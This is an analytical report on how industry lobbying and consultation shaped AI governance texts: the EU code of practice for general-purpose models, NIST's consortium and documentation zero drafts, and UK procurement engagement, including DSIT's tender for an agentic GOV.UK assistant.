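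About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 responses in a two-week comment period. The experts then had three weeks to deal with the responses before issuing the second draft on 19 December. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought the comments were making the text more specific but the chairs were struggling with "an insane schedule".

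### What a signature is worth

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) adds that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of conformity.

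Because signing the code is voluntary, companies had a source of influence over it that they lack over a standard. The drafters knew that a code no large developer signed would look like a failure. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some in the EU had made signatures the measure of success, which let providers dilute the text by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the final version, that it would not sign.

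Companies' threat not to sign the code was weaker than it looked, because a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show that its own methods work as well as the code's. Oueslati and Nemitz, a former Commission director, also point out that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' signatures.

### The complaint about privileged access

The most detailed criticism of the process came on 30 April 2025 in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl. The two groups interviewed insiders, obtained confidential lobby papers, and found that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total.

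Some 350 other organisations could attend only working-group meetings and plenaries, where they could not unmute themselves or type in a chat. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources also told the two groups that the organisers never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to do so.

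According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalled hearing at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers in the drafting process. It had a point about numbers, since the providers on the workshop list made up fewer than one in ten of the organisations involved, but many of the others were also businesses. EPD, a network that supports democracy, puts industry at nearly half of the participants and civil society at 11%.

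The chairs openly listed the workshops in the second draft, and there was good reason to hold them because the providers had knowledge that the drafters needed. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But the need for this knowledge does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes. An independent researcher who had read them could have challenged a company's claim that a test was impossible.

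The two groups also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner and had won a Microsoft award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large model providers, and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the contractors' position.

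According to the groups' sources, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries are the more serious concern, because thirteen drafters with three weeks to absorb 354 responses would have had to rely on them, and a summary can leave out an argument without anyone noticing. The groups did not present an example of a summary that left one out.

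The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before the groups published. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the groups said they still had no response when they prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in early June. The complaint concerned the consultants, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). In March, however, the Commission had said that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models.

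The chairs defended the result more than the process. A statement on the final safety chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu (2025), apparently written by the chairs, describes several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, with "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. BEUC, a consumer organisation that regularly criticises industry, praised the chairs' openness throughout the process in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

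In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati made a more serious charge, writing that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could comment on wording that the other participants had not seen. Nemitz and Oueslati did not name the companies or date the meetings.

### Outside evaluation, draft by draft

Successive drafts and published lobby papers make it possible to check whether companies' access changed the text of one requirement, that someone independent of the company should test an advanced model before release. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called this requirement arguably the most contentious measure in the code.

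*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) would commit signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The drafters did not define "sufficient", and asked readers when outside assessment might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

The second draft was clearer but required outside assessment in fewer cases. A provider needed outside assessors before release only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment.

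The experts recorded their reasons for the change. Providers had objected that the market for assessors was immature, that the measure could become a system of official pre-approval, and that it might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants had strongly urged mandatory testing. The experts set conditions to address both sides' concerns, and said these fitted their reading of the Act's preamble, which mentions both internal and independent external testing.

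This is better evidence of industry influence than anything public about JTC 21, because the drafters themselves linked the change to the objection. It is weaker evidence of capture, because assessors were scarce, as even Soder and Oueslati accepted while arguing for mandatory assessment.

The providers then asked for much more in a joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), which is marked "confidential" and does not name the companies that endorsed it. The paper is public because German law requires lobbyists to file their papers in a register. Google Germany's entry in that register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), shows that Google sent the paper to the German digital ministry on 25 February 2025.

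The providers wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only when both of the second draft's conditions applied instead of either one. A large developer with its own experts would never meet the second condition, so under this wording the code would not even encourage it to bring in outside assessors, however dangerous its new model might be.

In March, by contrast, Soder and Oueslati asked for outside assessment of every such model, unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The table shows what a developer would have to do under each text when a qualified assessor is available.

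| Text | New risk, expert staff | New risk, no expert staff | No added risk, expert staff | No added risk, no expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Providers' joint paper | Optional | Encouraged | Optional | Optional |
| Soder and Oueslati | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Final code | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |

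Companies also lobbied on the measure separately. A two-page Google paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), argued that mandatory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose trade secrets and would create bottlenecks. Google's one-page *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), written for members of the German parliament, described outside assessment as compulsory at every step of development. This overstated the requirement in the second draft, which let many models avoid outside assessment before release. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) accepted outside assessment after release but opposed "non-restrictive" access to models. It also proposed that the code recognise other methods, such as rewards for people who report flaws.

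Observers disagreed about the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes from the second draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The human rights group WITNESS says in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it objected to a move away from outside evaluation as the default. They can both be right if WITNESS was comparing the text with the first draft, since the institute said it was comparing it with the second. Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft "encouraging" but "still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and complained mainly about reporting duties.

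The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with two exemptions. A model is exempt if it is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been assessed. A provider is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had proposed. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the requirement survived earlier discussions about removing it.

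The companies' better access did not get them what they wanted on this point. They did gain a narrower duty than Soder and Oueslati wanted, since it covers tests of the model but not outside review of how the company manages risk. Google had said in its paper that "independent testing should be preferred" to third-party risk assessment. The final wording fits that request, although Google may have meant voluntary testing.

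### What the companies won elsewhere

A single clause can give a misleading picture of companies' influence, because drafters may resist them on one point and concede on another. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

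The clearest concession concerned large-scale illegal discrimination, which the second draft listed among the risks that every provider of an advanced model had to assess. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for assessing this risk to become optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. The companies evidently coordinated. Microsoft's paper and the providers' joint paper also share a full sentence about documentation.

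Another possible explanation for the change is that the chairs already doubted that this risk belonged on the list. The joint paper refers to an open question in which they had raised removing it themselves. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot know about, so the firms that build products on it should answer for violations of human rights. This is reasonable when a firm deliberately builds a discriminatory product, but less so when its CV-screening software marks down disabled applicants because of a bias in the underlying model, which the firm may be unable to find or repair. The final code kept discrimination off the mandatory list but requires providers to look for further risks that their model could pose.

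Some critics thought the drafts went beyond the law. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the code threatened to undermine the Act. If the drafts did go beyond the law, part of the softening corrected a legal error, though the companies also had an interest in making that argument.

Compliance with the code also became harder to check. The second draft contained provisional performance indicators. One would have given outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, and another would have let them publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. Google objected that the indicators would distract companies from safety work. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all of them, and the experts said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Competent checkers would agree on whether access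 took more than 30 days, but they could easily disagree on whether an evaluator is "adequately qualified".

Trade associations were fairly content with the final text. The software association BSA welcomed its flexibility and its protection of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The German association Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the early drafts but still complained of extensive, vaguely worded testing duties. Vague wording is a problem for companies too, because they cannot be sure when they have done enough.

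### Existing practice and the Frontier Model Forum

The safety chapter builds on what leading developers were already doing. In the code, as in several companies' own policies, a developer writes a safety framework, tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and ties the results to safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international commitments. CDT (2025), an American digital rights organisation, noted in a joint letter with other civil society groups that the chairs' explanatory material cited companies' frameworks, including those of Google, Meta and Amazon.

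The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, works at an earlier stage than the drafters. Its technical reports propose risk categories, evaluation methods and definitions of terms such as "threshold". Once the main developers share a vocabulary, drafters are likely to adopt it, much as European committees took definitions from ISO. The first draft's closing list of sources includes the G7 code of conduct and the companies' 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but not the Forum. Any influence the Forum had on the code is therefore more likely to have come through its members' frameworks and comments, and all four of its founders later signed the code.

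Industry's critics can also use an industry body's work. The civil society letter cited a hazard list from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that providers could identify a wider range of risks than the draft required.

Basing the code on existing practice may simply have been sensible. The leading developers had tried these methods on real models, few other people had, and the drafters, with ten months to write the code, could not wait for better science. This approach also makes the leading developers' practice a common minimum. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that several companies had published no safety framework and that many model reports left out safety evaluations.

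The same choice would suit companies that wanted to avoid new costs. It may also leave out risks they have done little work on, and burden smaller rivals without a safety team.

One way to test these explanations is to check whether the code demands more than the leading companies were already doing. It probably does on outside evaluation. Microsoft complained that the second draft's terms of access for outside evaluators went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", yet the final code still makes outside evaluation mandatory in most cases that involve new risks. If the experts had copied company practice, they would probably have let each company decide whether to invite evaluators. The treatment of discrimination suggests the opposite, since the companies did not want to assess this risk and the drafters removed it from the mandatory list.

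### The code since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties on new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, its powers begin a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The code remains voluntary, but the AI Office can now act against a signatory that breaks the underlying law.

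In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories besides xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The 21 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was still absent. The April list had 28 signatories besides xAI. By September eight of those had left, none of them large developers, and one new signatory had joined.

The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Much of the code's effect now depends on how the AI Office interprets phrases such as "adequately qualified", and the Taskforce gives companies a regular place to argue for their interpretation. In describing the Taskforce, the Commission mentions no role for the campaign groups and academics who commented on the drafts.

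## Comments and first drafts at NIST

At NIST, the US standards agency, public officials write the first text, and firms try to change it by commenting on drafts. NIST publishes written comments, so anyone can compare what a firm asked for with what NIST wrote next. JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent that comparison for the European standards.

### How NIST guidance acquires force

NIST usually begins with a request for information, a public notice that lists questions and a deadline for answers. It then holds workshops, publishes a draft, collects comments and revises the text, sometimes more than once. It followed these steps for its best-known AI text, the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered and which NIST published in January 2023. The work took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework explains how an organisation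 can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems, but it doesn't set acceptable levels of risk. For example, a firm that sells CV-screening software would learn from it to measure unfair rejections, but the framework doesn't specify how many are acceptable.

NIST is not a regulator, and firms may ignore its guidance, but that guidance can gain force in the same ways as a voluntary standard. A bank that buys the CV software can write NIST's framework into the contract, and state legislators can refer to it in laws. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, and a Texas law of 2025 each offered companies a legal defence that could rest partly on following the framework or a recognised equivalent. NIST reports that some standards also refer to the framework explicitly, and it has published "crosswalks" that match the framework to other standards. A comment that softens one sentence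 of NIST guidance may therefore also weaken what a contract requires or what a company must do to claim a legal defence.

Civil society groups also comment on NIST's drafts, often to ask for stronger duties. In March 2026, for example, EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and 17 other organisations commented on NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests for language models. They asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement and to encourage tests for particular fields, such as housing and lending.

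### The consortium and its new name

NIST also takes advice from a consortium it runs. The consortium began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 member organisations, and grew to about 280. Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Any organisation with relevant technical skills may apply, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), and NIST accepts complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Large firms can more easily spare skilled staff for the work, though this rule does not favour them directly.

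In May 2026 NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and widened its remit to measurement, innovation and adoption. The consortium will help to build ways of evaluating AI systems, support the use of AI in scientific research and promote AI technology developed in the United States. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The work falls to six task groups:

- a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV)
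- annotation for AI risks and validity
- methods of evaluation and measurement
- bias and other limitations of generative AI
- AI documentation cards
- chemical and biological security

The consortium got its new name after a change of government. The Biden administration founded the consortium to support its AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A month later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that gave NIST the lead on 31 policy actions. NIST now lists "solidifying American dominance in AI innovation" among its priorities and promotes an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach to international standards.

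Industry had asked for much of this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a trade association for American business, told NIST in October that it strongly supported industry-led, consensus-based standards, and cited principles it had published in 2019. BSA, an association whose members include IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, sent its *Business Software Alliance Comments* (2025) on the same day and described faster AI adoption as an objective it shared with NIST.

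This agreement is weak evidence of capture. Neither letter contained a request for NIST to rename the consortium or drop the word "safety", and the new administration was changing AI policy across the government. Some safety work also continued under the new name, including the task groups on bias and on chemical and biological security.

### Why NIST writes zero drafts

NIST launched its zero drafts project in March 2025 because people who use standards told it that they needed AI standards quickly and that standards bodies should hear from many more kinds of expert. These aims conflict, because a larger committee usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects views first, writes as thorough a draft as it can, and then offers the draft to a standards body as a proposal. A charity or a hospital statistician can comment by email without paying a membership fee, attending meetings or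 learning a committee's procedures.

NIST proposed four topics and asked which it should prioritize. It chose testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and the documentation of AI datasets and models, after adjusting them to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. The other two were a map of AI concepts and system structures, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. The choice fits an earlier ranking, in which NIST and its stakeholders listed transparency and TEVV among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards, and judged that conformity assessment still needed more scientific work.

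The outline on TEVV appeared first. NIST (2025) took comments on it until 12 September 2025 and described the planned text as an overarching framework for designing tests, with organisations defining their own requirements and objectives. The CV-screening firm would get help planning a fairness test but would still choose what result to aim for. *Leadership Conference Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard* (2025), from an American civil rights coalition, called it vital that AI standards include ways to address and avoid harm.

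The documentation project is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025, took comments on it until 17 October, and released a full draft in July 2026. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sets out what organisations should publish about their datasets and models. NIST took comments on this draft until 16 September 2026 and planned at least one more version. NIST may still use late comments when it contributes to the standards body's work, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

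Under the notice to reviewers, anyone who uses an AI assistant should disclose it and concentrate on practical advice that the assistant could not easily supply. This is a sensible precaution against information capture now that anyone can generate a long technical comment in minutes.

NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC committee SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. In the 2025 outline, NIST expected to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", though as one of many contributors.

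The handover limits the effect of NIST's control over drafting. A firm that fails to persuade NIST can try again in INCITS/AI and in SC 42, where it may have its own staff on the committee. The outcome may also matter outside the United States, because European committees often start from ISO/IEC texts.

NIST names three sources besides written comments: listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a working group of federal agencies, and the consortium. Its promise of a public record covers written submissions, so a member's suggestion in a consortium task group may be harder to trace.

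### Two sets of requests and the July 2026 draft

NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) contained two templates, one for datasets and one for models. Each lists fields, such as intended use, training or evaluation, for an organisation to fill in and publish. NIST recommended that organisations complete all 14 fields in the outline.

ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and NIST follows their convention. In a voluntary standard, an organisation has to meet the "shall" requirements only if it wants to claim conformity. NIST asked commenters how prescriptive the templates should be.

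The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the model template for its flexibility but asked NIST to leave out three items because of their "potential sensitivity and ambiguity". These were the types of algorithm used, the model's size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and its hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training). The Chamber also wanted less prescriptive language and protection for training datasets. It warned that documenting those datasets in detail could breach licences and contracts and expose firms to lawsuits.

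The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation that had also commented on the EU code, commented on the same outline. According to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a summary by the civil society project CADE, CDT objected mainly that the outline excluded whole AI systems. It argued that many of the most serious risks come from how models, data, user interfaces and other components interact. It also asked NIST to separate the datasets used at different stages of training and to give more attention to governance.

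The table compares these requests with the two NIST texts. The last column describes the July draft's base templates, except where it mentions the default profiles, which are more detailed versions in an annex.

| Request | September 2025 outline | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber: omit types of algorithm | A suggested item within a recommended field | Still included, but optional |
| Chamber: omit model size | An example in an appendix | Still an example, in the default profile |
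| Chamber: omit hyperparameters | Part of a recommended field | Still included, but optional |
| Chamber: use less prescriptive language | All 14 fields recommended | Of 15 fields, 2 required, 3 recommended and 10 optional |
| CDT: cover whole AI systems | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| CDT: separate datasets by stage of training | No field for the stage | A field in the default profile, recommended if training had several stages |
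| CDT: give governance a larger place | One field, for models only | A recommended field for both models and datasets |

The Chamber failed to get any of its three items removed. Omitting them would probably have done the public little harm, because an employer choosing CV-screening software seldom needs to know its hyperparameters, though it does need to know how often the software rejects qualified disabled applicants. That information belongs under evaluation, which NIST also made optional in both base templates, although the Chamber had not singled it out.

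The two required fields only identify the dataset or model. The CV-screening firm could therefore publish its model's name and version number, with no test results, and truthfully claim to conform to the base template. To conform to the default profile, it would have to add a short description, licence terms and a few other details, but evaluation results would still be recommended rather than required.

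In other respects the July draft is stricter than the outline. It requires documents to follow the structure of the templates, while the outline only recommended using them. If a firm publishes test results, it must put them in the evaluation field, where buyers and search software can find them. A firm that claims to conform must also state whether it means the base template or a particular profile. A buyer could demand the default profile in a contract and make the recommended fields compulsory.

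The changes on datasets also follow the Chamber's wishes only in part. The Chamber wanted NIST to favour transparency about models over detail about datasets. But the default profiles require a risk analysis for a dataset if someone has publicly traced harm to it or to a similar one, while they only recommend the analysis for a model in the same position. Model providers may relax the dataset requirements for information that they do not have or cannot reveal, which partly addresses the Chamber's worry about licences and BSA's request for more general descriptions of sensitive data and training methods.

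NIST did not accept CDT's main point and left out whole systems, saying it had found too little published work on documenting them. In its reply to the outline, CDT said it had identified several research frameworks for this purpose. Both statements may be true, since organisations have not necessarily tested a published framework in practice. The exclusion could still leave a good deal undocumented. If the CV-screening firm added a filter that discarded every application with a two-year gap in employment, a document about the model alone would not have to mention the filter. NIST has asked reviewers how it could cover such components without covering entire systems.

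CDT had more success with its requests on details. It asked for advice suited to organisations of different sizes, and the July draft tells them to adjust their documentation work to their size and capacity. Governance is now the only recommended field in the base template for models. However, NIST did not add a field for overlap between training and test data, which CDT wanted developers to disclose because it can make a model look better than it is.

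The Chamber's request for less prescriptive language therefore matches the largest change in content, while CDT's requests match several smaller ones. These matches do not show that the comments caused the changes. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that because the base templates must work in every context, they designed the templates "to maximize flexibility" and moved the stricter rules to the profiles. They do not say which comments persuaded them. The drafters of the EU's code for general-purpose models, by contrast, recorded the providers' objections to outside assessment beside the clause they had changed.

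The optional fields have a reasonable defence, because nobody has to use a voluntary standard and a small developer faced with 15 compulsory fields might publish nothing. But NIST stated in the outline that it wanted documentation people could compare across models, and an employer cannot compare two products if one seller leaves out the evaluation field. Whether the change served that aim depends on how many firms would have refused a stricter template, and neither association supplied an estimate. A researcher could learn more about what caused the change by reading every written comment on the outline and checking whether it was mainly firms that asked for flexibility or universities and public bodies too.

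### How much evidence firms supply

The Chamber's letter has three footnotes, one to NIST's outline and two to the Chamber's own publications. The letter's warning about licences and lawsuits, which might be its most useful expert knowledge, has no source. Tran and colleagues studied comments sent to ten federal agencies to see whether industry comments generally contain so little outside evidence.

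The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for notices about AI and kept 40 dockets, choosing only those that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The 40 dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, files without readable text and supplementary attachments. Businesses had sent 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

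A language model then extracted the citations from each comment. To check it, the researchers marked the citations in 101 documents by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of them, depending on the type of citation, and about four in five of the items it extracted were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, government material, legal sources and websites. They then compared groups using a statistical model that adjusted for comment length, differences between dockets, and repeat comments from the same organisation.

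In that model, a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. A trade association's comment of the same length cites nearly seven (1.67 times as many), and a civil society group's cites about nine (2.32 times as many). The table gives the ratios by type of source, with businesses set at 1. An asterisk marks a ratio that chance could explain.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
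|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The gap between civil society groups and trade associations is less certain than it looks in the table. Civil society groups cited 1.39 times as many sources overall, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.99, so the two may not differ.

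Trade associations clearly cited more legal and government sources than firms did, but not reliably more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write informally and their associations argue in the terms agencies use. If so, an association adds more legal skill than scientific evidence to its members' case. This matters for the argument from expertise, because an official who wants research on how AI systems behave would find more of it per page in comments from universities and civil society.

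More than half of the 779 commenters the researchers examined cited their own work at least once. No type of organisation stood out, although the researchers had also expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, in line with studies of the food industry. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, the largest category. Preprints, which are research papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of the research citations, and no group relied on them significantly more than another after the researchers controlled for length and organisation.

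Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their finding weakens one version of that idea, in which firms overwhelm officials with more research than anyone else can produce. It is a poorer test of Wagner's version, which concerns the total burden of material, because comparing comments at equal length removes the advantage of firms that can pay for more pages. In the researchers' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice the typical length would therefore cite between nine and ten sources, about as many as a civil society comment of typical length. The study also left out supplementary attachments, which are an obvious way to send an agency more than it can read.

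Firms may also have a large information advantage that a count of citations can't detect. Much of what they know from their own products has no public source to cite, and some of the sources counted as websites may be highly technical, because that category can include companies' technical reports as well as blog posts. But officials can't check an unsupported assertion as easily as a published study, and they would be justified in asking the Chamber for an example of a licence that NIST's template would breach.

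A long list of sources can make a group look more impartial than it is. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to officials, because these groups cite many kinds of evidence. They call businesses "issue advocates", who argue for one policy. Source counts cannot fully support these labels, because the researchers did not examine how commenters used each source. A campaign group could cite thirty studies that favour its position and ignore the rest.

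The study does not measure influence either. Many of the 40 dockets have not produced a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Even a comment that an agency discusses at length may have changed nothing. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a public comment. Love found that agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-funded groups, and argues that they did so partly to protect the rule in court.

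## Early market engagement and trade-body consultation in the UK

In the United Kingdom, firms often advise public buyers before those buyers have written their requirements, in talks that are less public than firms' requests for changes to NIST, which anyone can read. UK law calls these talks preliminary market engagement, and the *Procurement Act 2023* has governed them since 24 February 2025. Firms also reach officials through trade associations such as techUK, which now has a formal role in developing AI assurance, the testing, auditing and certification meant to show that an AI system or its developer meets stated criteria.

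### What a buyer may ask

*Preliminary market engagement notices PMEs Procurement Act 2023*, by the procurement data company Tussell, lists the six purposes for which the Act allows preliminary talks with suppliers. A buyer may use them to develop its requirements, design the procedure, entry conditions or award criteria, and prepare the tender documents. It may also use them to find capable suppliers, identify likely contract terms and build up suppliers' capacity. Suppliers can therefore influence almost everything that later bidders will have to meet. According to the UK government's *Guidance* (2024), the talks matter more under this Act because it gives buyers so much freedom to design their own competitions.

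Buyers do not have to hold early talks with suppliers, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that a buyer that does so must publish a notice or give its reasons for not publishing one. The notice can invite suppliers to take part or report talks that have already happened (Procurement Pathway's *Preliminary market engagement*). A buyer can therefore speak to a few firms first and tell the rest of the market afterwards.

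Buyers must also take steps to stop participants from gaining an unfair advantage. If one supplier has learned the likely budget, for example, the buyer can tell all the others. If the buyer cannot remove the advantage, it must exclude the supplier from the competition, though Pinsent Masons calls this a last resort. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, warns suppliers about this risk in *The Procurement Act 2023 preliminary market engagement* (2025) and advises them to be careful about sharing too much or giving overly prescriptive advice.

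These rules mainly protect competing suppliers. They could catch a requirement that only one firm can meet, but a lenient requirement that suits every firm gives none an unfair advantage, even if it leaves the public worse off.

### How an answer becomes a requirement

Suppose a council wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, and asks suppliers how accurate such a product can be. One firm replies that its assistant answers 95% of routine questions correctly. It adds that a serious supplier would hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. Both statements may be true and new to the council.

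The council could copy the first statement into its specification. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions a week, of which 800 are routine and 200 are complicated, for instance because a couple has just separated. The assistant answers 760 of the routine questions and 140 of the complicated ones correctly. It meets a specification of "95% of routine questions", yet 100 residents a week get a wrong answer, 60 of them in complicated cases. If the council had required 95% of all questions, the same product would have failed, because it answers only 90% correctly. An official who has never seen test results has little reason to question the word "routine".

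The council could use the second statement in several ways. Suppose firm A has the certificate and bids £400,000, while the smaller firm B has no certificate and bids £300,000. The council gives up to 60 marks for quality and up to 40 for price. The lowest bid gets the full 40, and a higher bid gets proportionally fewer. Both firms would earn the same quality marks if the certificate were ignored.

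| Use of the certificate | Effect on the bids | Winner and price |
|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | B cannot bid | A, £400,000 |
| Scoring criterion worth 15 marks | A gains 15 on quality and loses 10 on price | A, £400,000 |
| Scoring criterion worth 5 marks | A gains 5 on quality and loses 10 on price | B, £300,000 |
| Contract term: obtain a certificate within a year | B adds £20,000 to its bid; A loses 8 on price | B, £320,000 |

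The council might reasonably pay £100,000 more for a better-run supplier, though a management certificate does not guarantee more accurate answers.

### DSIT's notice for firms with their own models

One of the first uses of the new rules for advanced AI came from DSIT, which led on AI policy until the government broke it up in July 2026. On 25 March 2025 it published *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice of early market engagement. DSIT wanted an agentic assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, that could take actions for users as well as answer questions. The pilot would help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers. If it worked, a later phase would open the service to everyone.

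DSIT encouraged firms developing agents "with their own bespoke Large Language Models" to take part. It said the exercise would not be relevant to consultancies, or to firms offering digital services, deployment, integration or licensing, unless they had a partner. Integrators typically build services on models that other companies have trained.

There was a technical case for this preference. An integrator that works with several models can compare them and has less reason to favour one developer's testing methods, although a company that trains a model knows more about its limits and can change how it behaves. DSIT said that later procurements might suit the other firms. It also marked the opportunity as particularly suitable for small firms and charities, few of which train large language models.

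DSIT's engagement was a 30-minute webinar, less than six days after the notice. Each organisation could send two people and ask questions, and DSIT promised to publish a recording. The Department for Business and Trade's *AI³ Delivery Partners Project* (2025) gave suppliers 23 days' notice of a full-day session, where the department planned to explain its basic evaluation criteria and give tips for a strong bid. The department had more to discuss because it expected to spend £9 million on specialist teams, but its plan at least gave suppliers a chance to question the criteria before the tender.

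DSIT probably learned more from firms before the notice than at the webinar. In the notice, it described an earlier phase of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025 to explore how AI could change public services. Such talks could have affected the project's design before other firms knew it existed, but the notice does not record who suggested what.

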